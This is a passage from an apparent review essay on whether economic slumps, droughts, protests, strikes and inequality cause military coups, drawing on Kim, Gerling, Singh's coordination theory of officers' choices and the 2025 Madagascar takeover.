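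If growth follows a bell curve, it falls at least one standard deviation below average in about one year in six. Suppose the risk of a coup were zero in years of average or better growth and rose by 10 percentage points for each standard deviation below average. The overall rate would be about 4 percent a year, which is realistic, but every coup would follow below-average growth, and the average growth shortfall before a coup would be between 7 and 10 points. Cebotari and colleagues compared the years around coups with quieter periods in 192 countries. Growth in the year before a coup was more than 1 point lower than in quiet times, and about 2 points lower in low-income and sub-Saharan African countries.

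Kim's figure therefore can't describe slumps in general. Bad data and lasting slumps together don't explain the gap between the weather estimate and the ordinary ones either. If half of the variation in recorded growth were error, and half of the real variation were lasting and harmless, a true effect of 9 points would still show up as about 2 points in an ordinary regression, more than three times Kim's largest ordinary estimate. Two likely explanations remain: the weather estimate may apply only to a particular group of countries, or weather may also bring on coups in ways other than lowering income.

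### Countries that don't live by farming

Weather can be used to estimate the effect of growth only where weather affects growth. Miguel and colleagues chose sub-Saharan Africa because farming makes up much of its economy and the median country there irrigates only 1 percent of its cropland. They found no robust link between rainfall and growth in Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, Eastern Europe or the rich industrial countries, and they called the method inappropriate for those regions. More recently, *Democratic Tipping Points* (2020) similarly found that rainfall has a comparatively strong effect on farm output in the fifth of countries where agriculture has the largest share of the economy.

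Kim's use of temperature helps a little. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, found that hot years substantially reduce growth in poor countries and cut both industrial and farm output. But they also found that heat may lower a country's growth rate, not only one year's output, which would make the loss lasting. Under Kim's theory, a lasting loss should make power less valuable to seize and weaken the effect on coups.

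Cebotari and colleagues count more than half of all coups and coup attempts since 1950 as taking place outside sub-Saharan Africa. The weather evidence is of very little use in explaining those, including the long series in Bolivia, Argentina and Thailand. It is more relevant to recent coups, because sub-Saharan Africa accounts for about 71 percent of those from 2000 to 2023. For economies that depend on factories, services or software, researchers have no equivalent of a failed harvest that they can use in the same way.

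Burke (2011), in *Economic growth and political survival*, studied 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and added two instruments that also work outside farming economies: the prices of a country's commodity exports and the incomes of its export partners. Faster growth made irregular exits by national leaders less likely, in democracies and autocracies alike. This is the best sign that the effect is not confined to African farming countries. It doesn't directly test Kim's claim, though, because irregular exits don't include failed coup attempts, and because swings in commodity prices are close to the kind of shock that made little difference in Kim's study.

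### Droughts, food prices and protests

The weather method also assumes that rain affects coups only through income. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, instead used drought as an instrument for urban protests, with data on 39 sub-Saharan countries from 1990 to 2007. In West Africa, a drought added about 14 days of protest. She estimated that a drought, through its effect on protests, raises the chance of a coup attempt by 5.49 percentage points, roughly doubling the average risk of 5.6 percent.

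Gerling held economic growth constant, so her estimate is meant to capture the effects of drought other than lower national income. She argues that droughts barely affect the elite directly, because much of its money comes from mines and oil, but hurt city dwellers through food shortages and high prices. City dwellers can gather quickly near the seat of government, and their protests may show officers that others also want the leader gone.

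If she is right, some of rain's effect on coup risk does not come through growth, and Kim's method wrongly attributes that part to growth. In the earlier example, a drought added 3 points of coup risk and cut growth by 2 points. If 1 of those 3 points came from protests that had nothing to do with growth, the true effect of a seven-point drop in growth would be 7 points instead of 10.5.

Kim can reasonably answer that protests may be a step between lost income and a coup, which his method allows. He also found that part of the effect of slow growth on coups runs through protests. Gerling controls for growth with the sort of national statistics that Kim showed to be unreliable. If those figures miss some of the income that a drought destroys, her estimate of the effect of protests will include the effect of that missing income. The two results conflict more over whether growth prevents coups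 than over whether hardship leads to them. Hungry townspeople are suffering an economic shock whatever the national accounts record, but a government could reduce the danger that Gerling describes by keeping food affordable, without any extra growth.

Gerling's results depend heavily on one region. Before adding protests to the model, she finds that a drought raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 6 percentage points in West Africa and had almost no effect in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Droughts went with higher food prices in West and Southern Africa but not in East or Central Africa, which fits her explanation in West Africa but leaves the Southern African result unexplained. She also used the same rainfall cut-off, 459 millimetres a year, for every country. Dry countries therefore count as in drought nearly every year and wet ones almost never, so the estimate comes from countries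 whose rainfall moves above and below the cut-off.

In Gerling's ordinary regressions on this African sample, which use no instrument, a seven-point drop in growth goes with a rise of about 5.6 points in the risk of a coup attempt. That is far above the 0.08 to 0.6 points that Kim found without instruments and much closer to his weather estimate, which supports the idea that slumps are more dangerous in poor African countries than elsewhere. Part of this link probably comes from coups lowering growth, because Gerling compares coups with growth in the same year. Aya and Tucker (2026), in a later IMF paper also called *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup cuts growth by about 2.3 points in the year it happens and by about 5 points in total over the following five years, partly because of economic sanctions.

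*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011) reports that transitions to democracy in sub-Saharan Africa also become more likely after droughts. Its explanation is that people give up less by challenging the government when their incomes are temporarily low. This supports Kim's view that a temporary loss creates an opportunity, but a drought can lead to an election as well as to a coup.

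### Does a lasting loss protect the ruler?

Kim's oil result is the only direct support for the other half of his theory, and a weak effect of oil prices could have other explanations. Oil matters for growth mainly in exporting countries, so there are fewer cases to study. Oil money also goes first to the government, which can use it to keep soldiers and officials loyal, whereas a failed harvest hits households.

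Studies of natural resources have reached conflicting conclusions. Brausmann and Grieg found that discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, which bring lasting gains, helped autocrats stay in power. In their model, a richer ruler is harder to overthrow, so potential attackers wait longer, and this effect outweighs the appeal of a larger prize. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, Cebotari and colleagues found that rising resource income and better export prices went with a higher risk of coups, probably because more money made power more worth seizing. Kim found hardly any effect.

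These studies measure different things. A discovery promises income far into the future, while a jump in export prices puts cash in the treasury now, and Cebotari and colleagues say that none of their results establishes cause. Still, if the effect on the prize can outweigh the effect on the ruler's strength, or the reverse, an average near zero doesn't prove that lasting shocks don't matter, because they may have large effects in opposite directions in different countries.

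Krishnarajan found in his doctoral dissertation, *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, that income from natural resources protects autocracies during economic crises. A ruler with oil revenue can keep paying his supporters when the rest of the economy shrinks. A competent civil service protected democracies. The dissertation includes a paper on autocracies that covers all irregular removals of leaders, not only coups. He also found that slumps and bouts of high inflation were especially destabilising, which again suggests that annual growth is too narrow a measure of hardship.

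### Slumps during and after the Cold War

Krishnarajan's earlier draft tested whether the effect of growth on coups changed when the Cold War ended. He argued that many governments had depended on the United States or the Soviet Union for money and political support. The superpowers cared about these governments' loyalty, not their growth rates, so the rulers they backed could survive a slump. When that support ended, rulers had to rely on people at home who noticed when the money ran out.

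He related coup attempts to growth in the previous year, controlling for income, democracy, wars, oil production and the time since the last attempt. During the Cold War, growth had no clear effect. After it, he estimates, a seven-point drop in growth raised the odds of an attempt by about a third, which would increase the later period's average risk of 2.4 percent to a little over 3 percent. The results were similar when he averaged growth over up to five years, so long slumps seem to matter as well as short ones, contrary to what one would expect from Kim's theory.

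The difference between the two periods could plausibly be due to chance, since the gap between the two estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error. Only 47 country-years after the Cold War contain a coup attempt, compared with 185 in the earlier period. Krishnarajan also found that slumps raised the risk of a coup more in more democratic countries, especially during the Cold War, a period for which Burke found similar effects in democracies and autocracies. Even in the later period, Krishnarajan's estimate of less than one extra percentage point is far below Kim's 9 to 11.

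### The coups since 2020

The recent African coups came at a time of overlapping economic shocks. The pandemic slowed growth, and the war in Ukraine pushed up food and fuel prices from 2022, after the 2020 and 2021 coups in Mali, Chad and Sudan. The timing seems to support the view that downturns cause coups, and Cebotari and colleagues used these years as a test. They trained a random forest on data from 1970 to 2019 and used it to estimate each country's coup risk for 2020 to 2022. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts country-years by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth was below 3 percent. The model used 55 predictors, all from the year before.

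Growth was among the leading predictors. Risk rose as growth fell below about 2 to 4 percent, but growth above 5 or 6 percent did not reduce it further. Food inflation above 10 to 15 percent also raised the risk, and weak growth raised it more when prices were rising fast. A slump raised the risk much more in countries that were poor, unequal or had recently had a coup, and good growth also reduced it more there. In countries with strong institutions, shocks made little difference. Regressions that assume the same growth effect in every country hide this difference, just as they may hide an effect of income. Miguel and colleagues found no such difference between richer and poorer countries in their study of civil conflict, but they studied only African countries, whose incomes varied much less.

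Ten countries had coups or attempts in the test period. Nine of them, all but Myanmar, were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk. The other 16 on that list had no coup. Cebotari and colleagues say that the model succeeded mainly by picking out lasting differences between countries, such as poverty and a young population, and much less by detecting recent shocks. Its record is therefore good evidence about where coups happen but weak evidence that the downturn of 2020 to 2022 set them off. Cebotari and colleagues also say that many African economies came through the pandemic fairly well, while security and political stability got worse.

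The size and location of the wave also provide little evidence of a worldwide economic trigger. Cebotari and colleagues count 15 coups and attempts from 2020 to early September 2023, or about four a year, compared with three a year in the 2010s and twelve a year in the 1960s. All but one were in sub-Saharan Africa, although the economic shocks were global.

Over the longer run, they found that economic instability contributed most to coup risk from the 1970s to the 1990s and that political instability has since become more important. This could be consistent with Krishnarajan's finding that growth mattered only after the Cold War. Coups could have become more sensitive to slumps while slumps became less common, so that economic trouble explained fewer coups in total.

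In individual countries, the economy is mostly a background factor. The model rated Niger and Gabon as high risks before their 2023 coups, and the main reasons in both cases included weak growth, recent coups and a young population. But armed conflict and political instability contributed most to Niger's risk, while inequality, weak democracy and poor governance contributed most to Gabon's. Protests over corruption and a disputed parliamentary election preceded Mali's 2020 coup. Burkina Faso's soldiers complained that the government had failed to equip them against jihadist groups. Sudan's generals took over in October 2021, shortly before they were due to hand leadership of the ruling council to civilians.

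Niger's new rulers blamed insecurity and poor economic and social management for the coup, but Cebotari and colleagues report speculation about a more personal motive. The president was said to be planning to dismiss the head of the Presidential Guard, who led the coup, and to force five generals into retirement.

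## How does an officer decide whether to join a coup?

Whatever his motives, the guard commander in Niger needed other officers to go along with him, or at least to stay in their barracks. We can learn little from national income figures about how those officers choose. They may have only hours to decide, they can't be sure what is happening across the city, and they can lose their careers or their lives if they choose wrong.

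In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh, who found no link between growth and coup attempts, studied how officers decide whether to join a coup. He combined his interviews in Ghana with data on 471 coup attempts worldwide and closely examined seven Ghanaian attempts from 1967 to 1981.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which, as Good Authority quotes him, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejects two other accounts. In the first, a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins, so an officer should compare the two sides' military strength. In the second, it is an election among soldiers, in which officers back the side they agree with and the more popular side wins.

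One regimental commander might prefer the government while another prefers the plotters. If they back the same side, nobody fights, and one of them gets the ruler he wanted. Both most want to avoid backing different sides, because their men would then shoot at each other. Each will therefore support the side he likes less if he is sure the other commander will support it. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

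Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, according to a review by the historian Danny Orbach, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They said they backed the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers'. These interviews alone are not decisive, because an officer who supported an unpopular regime has good reason to remember it this way. But the theory also explains two familiar features of coups. Few people die in most of them because officers don't want to sacrifice their men for a side they expect to lose, and plotters try to capture the radio station early because it lets them reach every barracks at once.

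According to Singh, plotters should use their broadcasts to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, rather than to argue that their cause is just. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true, which Singh calls "making a fact".

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is his hardest case for the battle theory. The plotters had the support of the top officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

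### When officers don't follow the broadcast

Coups have also failed after plotters took over television stations. In Turkey in 2016, they seized the state broadcaster and CNN Turk but not President Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. In Benin in December 2025, an elite unit announced its takeover on television after soldiers had failed to seize the president, according to the Journal of Democracy. The plotters then took senior generals hostage, apparently to force negotiations. With the president still free, officers had reason to doubt that the coup had already won.

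Orbach thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. His examples predate 1950, when Singh's data begin. In Germany on 20 July 1944, the conspirators assured fellow officers that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear Hitler had survived, this was no longer credible, because both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the city centre, and some senior generals were inclined to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The plotters regarded his authority as divine, and their support collapsed.

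These cases qualify the theory without refuting it. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had reason to stay out of a coup if he expected his own men to obey him. Shared beliefs therefore matter during a coup because they help officers predict what others will do. Singh may have seen little of this in Ghana, where no leader had that kind of authority. Seven of his eight detailed cases are Ghanaian, so it is hard to know how far his conclusions apply elsewhere. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, similarly argues that a coup in a country used to them needs a different analysis from one like Chile's in 1973, which broke with a long democratic tradition.

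One of the Ghanaian cases also fits the theory poorly. Singh argues that the 1967 attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what other officers heard, creating a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz reads this as a case in which loyalty mattered more than messaging. She also suggests that some plotters fail to produce a convincing message because the government is popular, in which case that popularity would help explain why their coups fail.

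### Why generals succeed more often

Singh sorts coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals lead most coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and enlisted men and officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom. He finds that coups led by higher ranks are more likely to succeed.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) identifies the leaders of 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It separates "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, from "combat officers", for whom the army is a job. The classification depends more on position than on rank. Colonel Nasser was a combat officer when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952, but an elite officer when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, because by then he sat in the ruling junta. Elite officers succeeded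 in 76.4 percent of their 191 attempts, and combat officers in 29 percent of their 286.

Singh's explanation is that senior officers can more easily convince others that the outcome is settled. They know the other commanders, can call them together and sound credible when they claim to speak for the army. In a review also titled *Seizing Power* (2016), Mitchell Sutton suggests, more simply, that higher-ranking officers may command more force. That is hard to rule out, particularly because elite officers include the heads of presidential guards. However, majors and colonels are closest to the troops and their weapons, so if force decided coups, we would expect them to succeed more often than they do.

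Sub-Saharan Africa is poorer than Asia, but this seems to have made little difference to whether coups succeeded, after accounting for the type of officer who led them. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, 46 percent of coup attempts succeeded in sub-Saharan Africa and 56 percent in Asia. Combat officers led about two-thirds of the African attempts but fewer than half of the Asian ones. If each type of officer had succeeded at its worldwide rate, the success rates would have been 45 and 55 percent.

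### The joining threshold

The plotter's formula compares a coup with the life he has now. An officer who learns that a coup is under way no longer has that choice, because it will succeed or fail whatever he prefers. He can join or stay out, which gives him four possible payoffs:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | w | f |
| He stays out | n | s |

His bystander payoff is n. If the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is worth p × w + (1 − p) × f and staying out is worth p × n + (1 − p) × s. Joining is better when

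p × (w − n) > (1 − p) × (s − f)

which rearranges to

p > (s − f) / [(s − f) + (w − n)]

The right-hand side is his joining threshold. It compares what he loses by joining a coup that fails, s − f, with what he misses by staying out of one that succeeds, w − n. If the two are equal, he joins if the coup is more likely to succeed than fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer's income is 1 if he stays out and the coup fails, 5 if he joins and it succeeds, and 0.8 if he stays out and it succeeds. If he joins and it fails, he faces prison or exile, which we treat as an income of 0.1. Suppose also that his satisfaction is the natural logarithm of his income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. His satisfaction is then 0 for s, 1.61 for w, −0.22 for n and −2.30 for f. Joining a failed coup leaves him 2.30 worse off than staying out, and staying out of a successful one leaves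 him 1.83 worse off than joining. His threshold for joining is therefore a success probability of 2.30 / (2.30 + 1.83), or 0.56.

| Case | s | w | n | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary income doubles, whoever governs | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| All four incomes double | 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Only the reward for joining doubles | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
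| Winners punish officers who stayed out | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Coup makes him worse off even if he joins | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Doubling the officer's ordinary income deters him because he has more to lose by joining a coup that fails and less to gain by joining one that succeeds. This works only if he keeps the higher income under either government. If a new ruler would take it away, n stays at 0.8 and the threshold is only 0.62.

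When all four incomes double, the threshold doesn't change, because the ratios between them stay the same. But prison may be no more comfortable in a rich country than in a poor one. If f stays at 0.1 while the other three double, the threshold rises to 0.62. General prosperity may therefore deter insiders a little, but much less than prosperity that reaches only those who stay out.

An officer who expects the winners to punish neutrality will join at worse odds, as the purge row shows. Capozza (2026) makes this argument in *When Coups Win*, using a model where the losers face a purge, so officers who might have waited take sides early. But he adds that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because if they are frightening enough, nobody wants to live under them even as an ally. In the formula, w then falls along with n.

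In the last row, the officer has no grievance, and the coup would leave him worse off even if he joined the winners. He would still join if he put its chance of success above 0.6, because staying out of a successful coup would be worse. This is why beliefs about the outcome can outweigh grievances once a coup has started. Across the table, changes in pay, rewards and fear move the threshold for joining between 0.42 and 0.72. A convincing broadcast, or news that the president has fled, could raise an officer's estimate of the odds from 0.2 to 0.9 in an afternoon.

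### Why the same army can go either way

The formula treats the chance of success as given, but that chance depends on how many officers join, so their expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling. Suppose an army has 100 officers, all with a threshold of 0.56, and the probability that a coup succeeds equals the share of officers who join. If each expects only five others to join, he puts the chance of success at about 0.05 and stays out, so nobody joins and the coup fails. If each expects 95 others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds.

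If the officers' ordinary incomes double, the threshold becomes 0.72. An army that expects the coup to fail will still stay out, and an army that expects it to succeed will still join. The second outcome is ruled out only if bystanders do at least as well as joiners after a successful coup. If joiners do even slightly better, an officer who is sure the coup will succeed should join it.

A higher threshold still helps prevent coups. If officers expect 60 of their colleagues to join, they all join when the threshold is 0.56, but when it is 0.72 they all stay out and the coup collapses. Better pay raises the threshold, so plotters must create a stronger expectation of victory, which is harder for a handful of captains than for the chief of staff.

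Game theorists have a more precise version of this result for situations in which each person has slightly different and imperfect information, which they call global games. Suppose a coup succeeds if at least 40 percent of officers join. An officer at the tipping point can't tell whether he is more or less optimistic than his colleagues, so he treats every possible share of joiners as equally likely and puts the coup's chance of success at 0.6. If the threshold, meaning the lowest chance of success at which officers will join, is 0.56, he joins and the coup succeeds, but if it is 0.72, he stays out and the coup fails. In general, the coup succeeds if the share of officers it needs is smaller than one minus the threshold.

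In this version, money has a predictable effect on which coups succeed, but that result depends on officers relying mostly on private information. If they all get the same strong evidence, such as a radio announcement or a huge crowd, and know that the others have it too, both outcomes become possible again. Good pay may therefore protect a government less on the day of a coup, when everyone is following the same broadcast, than in quieter times.

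A country's own coup history is also public knowledge. Singh found that past successes make later coups more likely to succeed, and he argues that this is because they raise officers' estimates of the odds. The LSE project associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher, partly because it makes coordination easier for future plotters. This fits the coup trap, and it suggests that officers should learn more from their own army's past than from a neighbour's, since they need to predict what their colleagues will do. Singh takes this view of the recent African wave, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. The Strategy Bridge is less convinced that history matters so much, since officers may decide that earlier plotters were incompetent and that a new, respected leader will do better.

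### What officers learn from a protest

Protesters, like officers, must judge whether others will join them, because a small crowd is much easier to beat back than a large one. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* explains that each citizen becomes more willing to protest as he expects others to turn out. A government can't easily hide a very large crowd, and every officer in the capital sees it.

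*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models how protests affect this decision. Each citizen knows something about how strong the government is, and the size of a protest combines what they know. A large protest tells an officer that the government may be weak. He also knows that the other officers have seen the same crowd, so he becomes more confident about what they will do. Officers therefore react more strongly to a protest than its information about the government alone would justify. In terms of the joining threshold, a protest can raise every officer's estimate of p without changing anyone's pay.

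The model predicts that protests lead to coups more often where the press is free, because citizens are better informed and the size of the crowd is therefore a better signal. Casper and Tyson tested this with data from many countries and found that protests raised the chance of a coup attempt, more so where the media were freer. According to The Journalist's Resource, they report that the effect of protests changes almost four times as much when a country moves from a partly free press to a fully free one, presumably compared with the move from a controlled press to a partly free one. They cite Libya in 2011 as an example. It had no independent press and hardly any social media, so the protests there were of little use to ambitious insiders. Gaddafi faced a NATO-backed rebellion but no coup.

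A free press can also work against plotters. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (2021), Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin note that informed citizens may protest to bring a ruler back after a palace coup. Officers who expect such protests will think a coup is less likely to succeed, and Turkey in 2016 is a plausible example. Singh holds that civilians don't matter much during a coup unless they can influence officers, but that exception is a large one if crowds change what officers expect of one another.

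Peaceful protests may also change an officer's incentives. Johnson and Thyne (2018), among others, argue that soldiers facing peaceful crowds may side with them and remove the government. Commanders know that their men have no training in policing, that some sympathise with the protesters and that an order to shoot could split the army. If the alternative to a coup is a massacre or a mutiny, staying loyal becomes less attractive. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, accept this logic for cases such as Egypt in 2011 but argue that it fails in countries fighting an insurgency.

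### Strikes during insurgencies

Soldiers fighting guerrillas often suspect the guerrillas are behind any protest, so they are unlikely to join the protesters. But they may decide the government is too weak to stop them. Gläßel and colleagues argue that this gives officers a motive for a coup but not the means. Strikes also give officers a powerful ally in business owners, who lose money and so want a government that will refuse the workers' demands.

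In Argentina, strikes spread in 1975 while the army was fighting two guerrilla groups. That year officers met regularly with leading businessmen in the offices of the director of Citroën and discussed who would be in a future government and how to repress supposed Marxists in the factory unions. The army took power on 24 March 1976. In Venezuela in the 1960s, soldiers also worried about subversion, but the insurgents never won over the workers. Business had no reason to want a coup, and the army staged none during the main insurgency. Plotters had launched revolts between 1959 and 1962 but could not win over the main garrisons in Caracas and Maracay.

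Gläßel and colleagues then tested the idea on counterinsurgencies around the world from 1950 to 2005. In their estimates, the yearly risk of a coup attempt rises from 6.7 percent with no strikes to 46.2 percent with five. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 13 to 81 percent. A single strike raises the risk to about 11 percent, which is a safer guide to the typical case. Demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks had no clear effect. Slow growth also went with more attempts. A seven-point drop in growth raised the odds by a little over a fifth, close to what Gassebner and colleagues' figures imply.

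The order of events supports their account. Using weekly data for 1990 to 2017, Gläßel and colleagues found that strikes became more frequent before coup attempts and stayed rare afterwards, whereas demonstrations often followed the attempts. Some of the link that other studies find between protests and coups may therefore exist because coups cause protests. In countries without an insurgency, strikes and other kinds of unrest were all associated with a modestly higher risk of a coup attempt, and the association was no stronger for strikes.

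These results help connect economic hardship to the decisions of officers who are not poor. As Kim and Gerling found, a slump or a drought can bring people into the streets. A colonel who is satisfied with his own pay may see the crowds and conclude that the government will fall.

### Do the causes of attempts also predict success?

In an article quoted in The World's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), Singh named three conditions that made countries vulnerable to the coup attempts of 2021 and early 2022: recent successful coups, low economic development, and a regime that is neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. Recent coups fit his point about development. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that 22 of the 29 coups and attempts since 2010 took place in countries in the lowest tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index.

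The main statistical evidence for his theory of coup success is the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups. On this account, poverty helps explain why officers attempt coups, but not why some succeed.

The economy can affect a coup's chances even if success rates hardly change with it, because researchers observe success rates only for the coups that someone thought worth attempting. Suppose plotters in ten countries will act if the chance of success is at least 0.4. In good years, the chance is 0.45 in two of the countries and 0.3 in the other eight, so there are two attempts with an average chance of 0.45. A slump raises the chance by 0.15 everywhere, so there are now ten attempts with an average chance of 0.48. The slump has made every government easier to overthrow, but its effect appears almost entirely in the number of attempts, not in the success rate.

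Capozza argues that the success rate stays near one-half because plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk. On this view, the rate reflects how much risk plotters accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. He says it barely changes even when the number of attempts collapses. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but this higher rate does not contradict him, because 18 flips of a fair coin would produce at least 12 heads about one time in eight.

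Powell (2012) dealt with the problem by using a two-stage statistical model. The first stage estimates which conditions lead to an attempt, and the second estimates which of them affect success, accounting for plotters choosing their moment. Powell also distinguished soldiers' disposition, meaning how much they would gain from a successful coup, from their ability to carry one out. Low pay affects disposition, while a protest can affect both. The distinction is useful but not clean, because officers with a strong motive will try at worse odds and so fail more often.

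This may explain part of the gap in success rates between elite and combat officers. If both waited for the same odds, they should succeed about equally often. But a captain gains far more from becoming president than a defence minister does, and he gives up less if he fails, so he may rationally accept a one-in-three chance that a minister would refuse. Income could then affect how often coups succeed by changing which officers are tempted to try. Albrecht and colleagues report that combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, or 67 percent, compared with 60 percent over the whole period. That increase is too small to show that economic conditions are tempting more of them.

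### Madagascar, October 2025

The protests that led to the fall of Madagascar's President Andry Rajoelina began on 25 September 2025, when young people in the capital, Antananarivo, demonstrated against water and power cuts. Rajoelina dismissed his government four days later, but the protests continued and the demonstrators called for him to resign.

On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit, called on the rest of the security forces to refuse orders to shoot. They left their barracks, joined the protesters and went with them into the city centre. The next day the unit claimed command of the whole army and put forward a new chief of staff. Rajoelina denounced what he called an illegal attempt to seize power. Part of the gendarmerie, the military police force, also went over to the protesters, and Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and a CAPSAT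 colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. Randrianirina took the oath as president three days later.

CAPSAT mainly handles personnel and administration, so it was not an obvious favorite to win a battle. But its mutiny in 2009 had helped bring Rajoelina himself to power, and officers across the country knew that a government had fallen after CAPSAT changed sides. When it did so again, other officers had good reason to expect the same result.

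By 11 October, the protests had been visible for more than two weeks, and the dismissal of the government had shown that Rajoelina was under pressure. An officer who was unsure about his colleagues on 24 September would have had much better evidence by then.

The unit asked for little in its appeal, since a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd risks less than one who storms the palace, particularly if many others refuse too. In the earlier example, suppose that an officer who only refuses to fire ends up with an income of 0.5 instead of 0.1 if the coup fails. His joining threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.27. Small acts of disobedience can therefore spread even when the odds of success would keep most officers out of an open coup, and each refusal makes the government look weaker to the next soldier.

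On 12 October, CAPSAT claimed to command the whole army, though it had not defeated the other units. Their commanders then had to decide whether to contradict it. This closely matches what Singh calls "making a fact."

The sequence also fits the idea of a coup as an election. Soldiers live with the same power cuts as everyone else, and some may have joined because they agreed with the protesters. The timing can't show whether soldiers joined out of agreement or to be on the winning side, and many probably had both motives.

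It is also unclear whether more growth would have kept Rajoelina in power. People were protesting years of failing services in one of the world's poorest countries, not a sudden slump. Reliable water and electricity might have kept them off the streets, and without the crowds, CAPSAT's soldiers would have had much less reason to think the rest of the army would follow them.

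## Whose prosperity matters: the soldiers', the elite's or everyone's?

Madagascar's government had failed the public, but soldiers and members of parliament removed it. Money might have saved Rajoelina. Repairs to the power grid might have kept the crowds at home, better conditions might have kept CAPSAT in its barracks, and larger favours might have kept politicians and police commanders on his side. Doubling the pay of 10,000 officers is far cheaper than doubling the income of 30 million people, so it matters a good deal whose income affects the risk of a coup.

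### Inequality between classes

The broadest claim is that a wide gap between rich and poor makes coups more likely. Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, tested this in 128 developing countries from 1960 to 2008. He found that inequality between social classes made coups more likely but had no discernible effect on civil wars.

His explanation is partly about the army. Inequality makes people fight harder over the division of wealth, which produces unrest and threatens rulers. Rulers of unequal countries also do less "structural coup-proofing", which means dividing the armed forces so that no commander can easily seize power alone. A ruler might set up a presidential guard to balance the army, for example. But coup-proofing also makes the army worse at fighting rebels. An unequal country therefore tends to have a strong, undivided army that can crush a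 rebellion and can also overthrow the government. Houle's evidence is consistent with this explanation, since inequality went with more political instability and less coup-proofing, and coup-proofing went with more civil war.

In the model that the economists Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni present in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), the rich elite of an unequal country builds up the army to prevent democracy, but a stronger army demands larger concessions or takes power for itself. A new democracy inherits the problem because it can't reform the army at once.

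Other studies have found no significant effect of economic inequality on coups, including Collier and Hoeffler's *Coup Traps* (2005) and *Grand Extortion* (2006). Income inequality also failed the three-million-regression test. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman describe mixed results from earlier research on whether inequality affects a country's type of government. The results are mixed partly because, in theory, inequality gives the poor more to gain from changing the government and the rich more reason to stop them.

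Houle's sample may explain some of the disagreement, since he left out rich countries, where coups hardly ever happen. The choice of control variables may explain more, because controlling for unrest can hide the effect of inequality. It can also hide the effect of growth, but that effect remained even with the control, so the evidence for inequality is weaker than the evidence for growth.

Even if Houle is right, greater equality may have a drawback, because part of its benefit would come from rulers dividing their armies, which he finds makes civil war more likely.

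### Inequality between ethnic groups

An overall measure of inequality can't show whether the poor could act together, so Houle and Bodea (2017), in *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, studied 141 ethnic groups in 32 countries from 1960 to 2005. For each group, they estimated how far its income and wealth differed from those of other groups and how unequal its members were.

A gap between groups made a group more likely to stage a coup only when the group's own members were fairly equal. Suppose northerners earn 500 dollars a year on average and southerners 1,500. If nearly every northerner earns about 500, a northern colonel can tell his fellow northern officers that they all have the same complaint and would all gain from the same change. If some northerners own factories while others beg, they have less in common, and the rich ones may prefer to protect what they have.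 Houle and Bodea argue that equality within a group makes a coup both more appealing and easier to organise. This also fits Singh's view of coups, because an officer who shares his colleagues' background and complaints can more easily guess what they will do.

The idea behind this is old. Houle's *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* (2015) opens with a passage from the sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross, who thought a society with many overlapping divisions was in less danger than one split along a single line.

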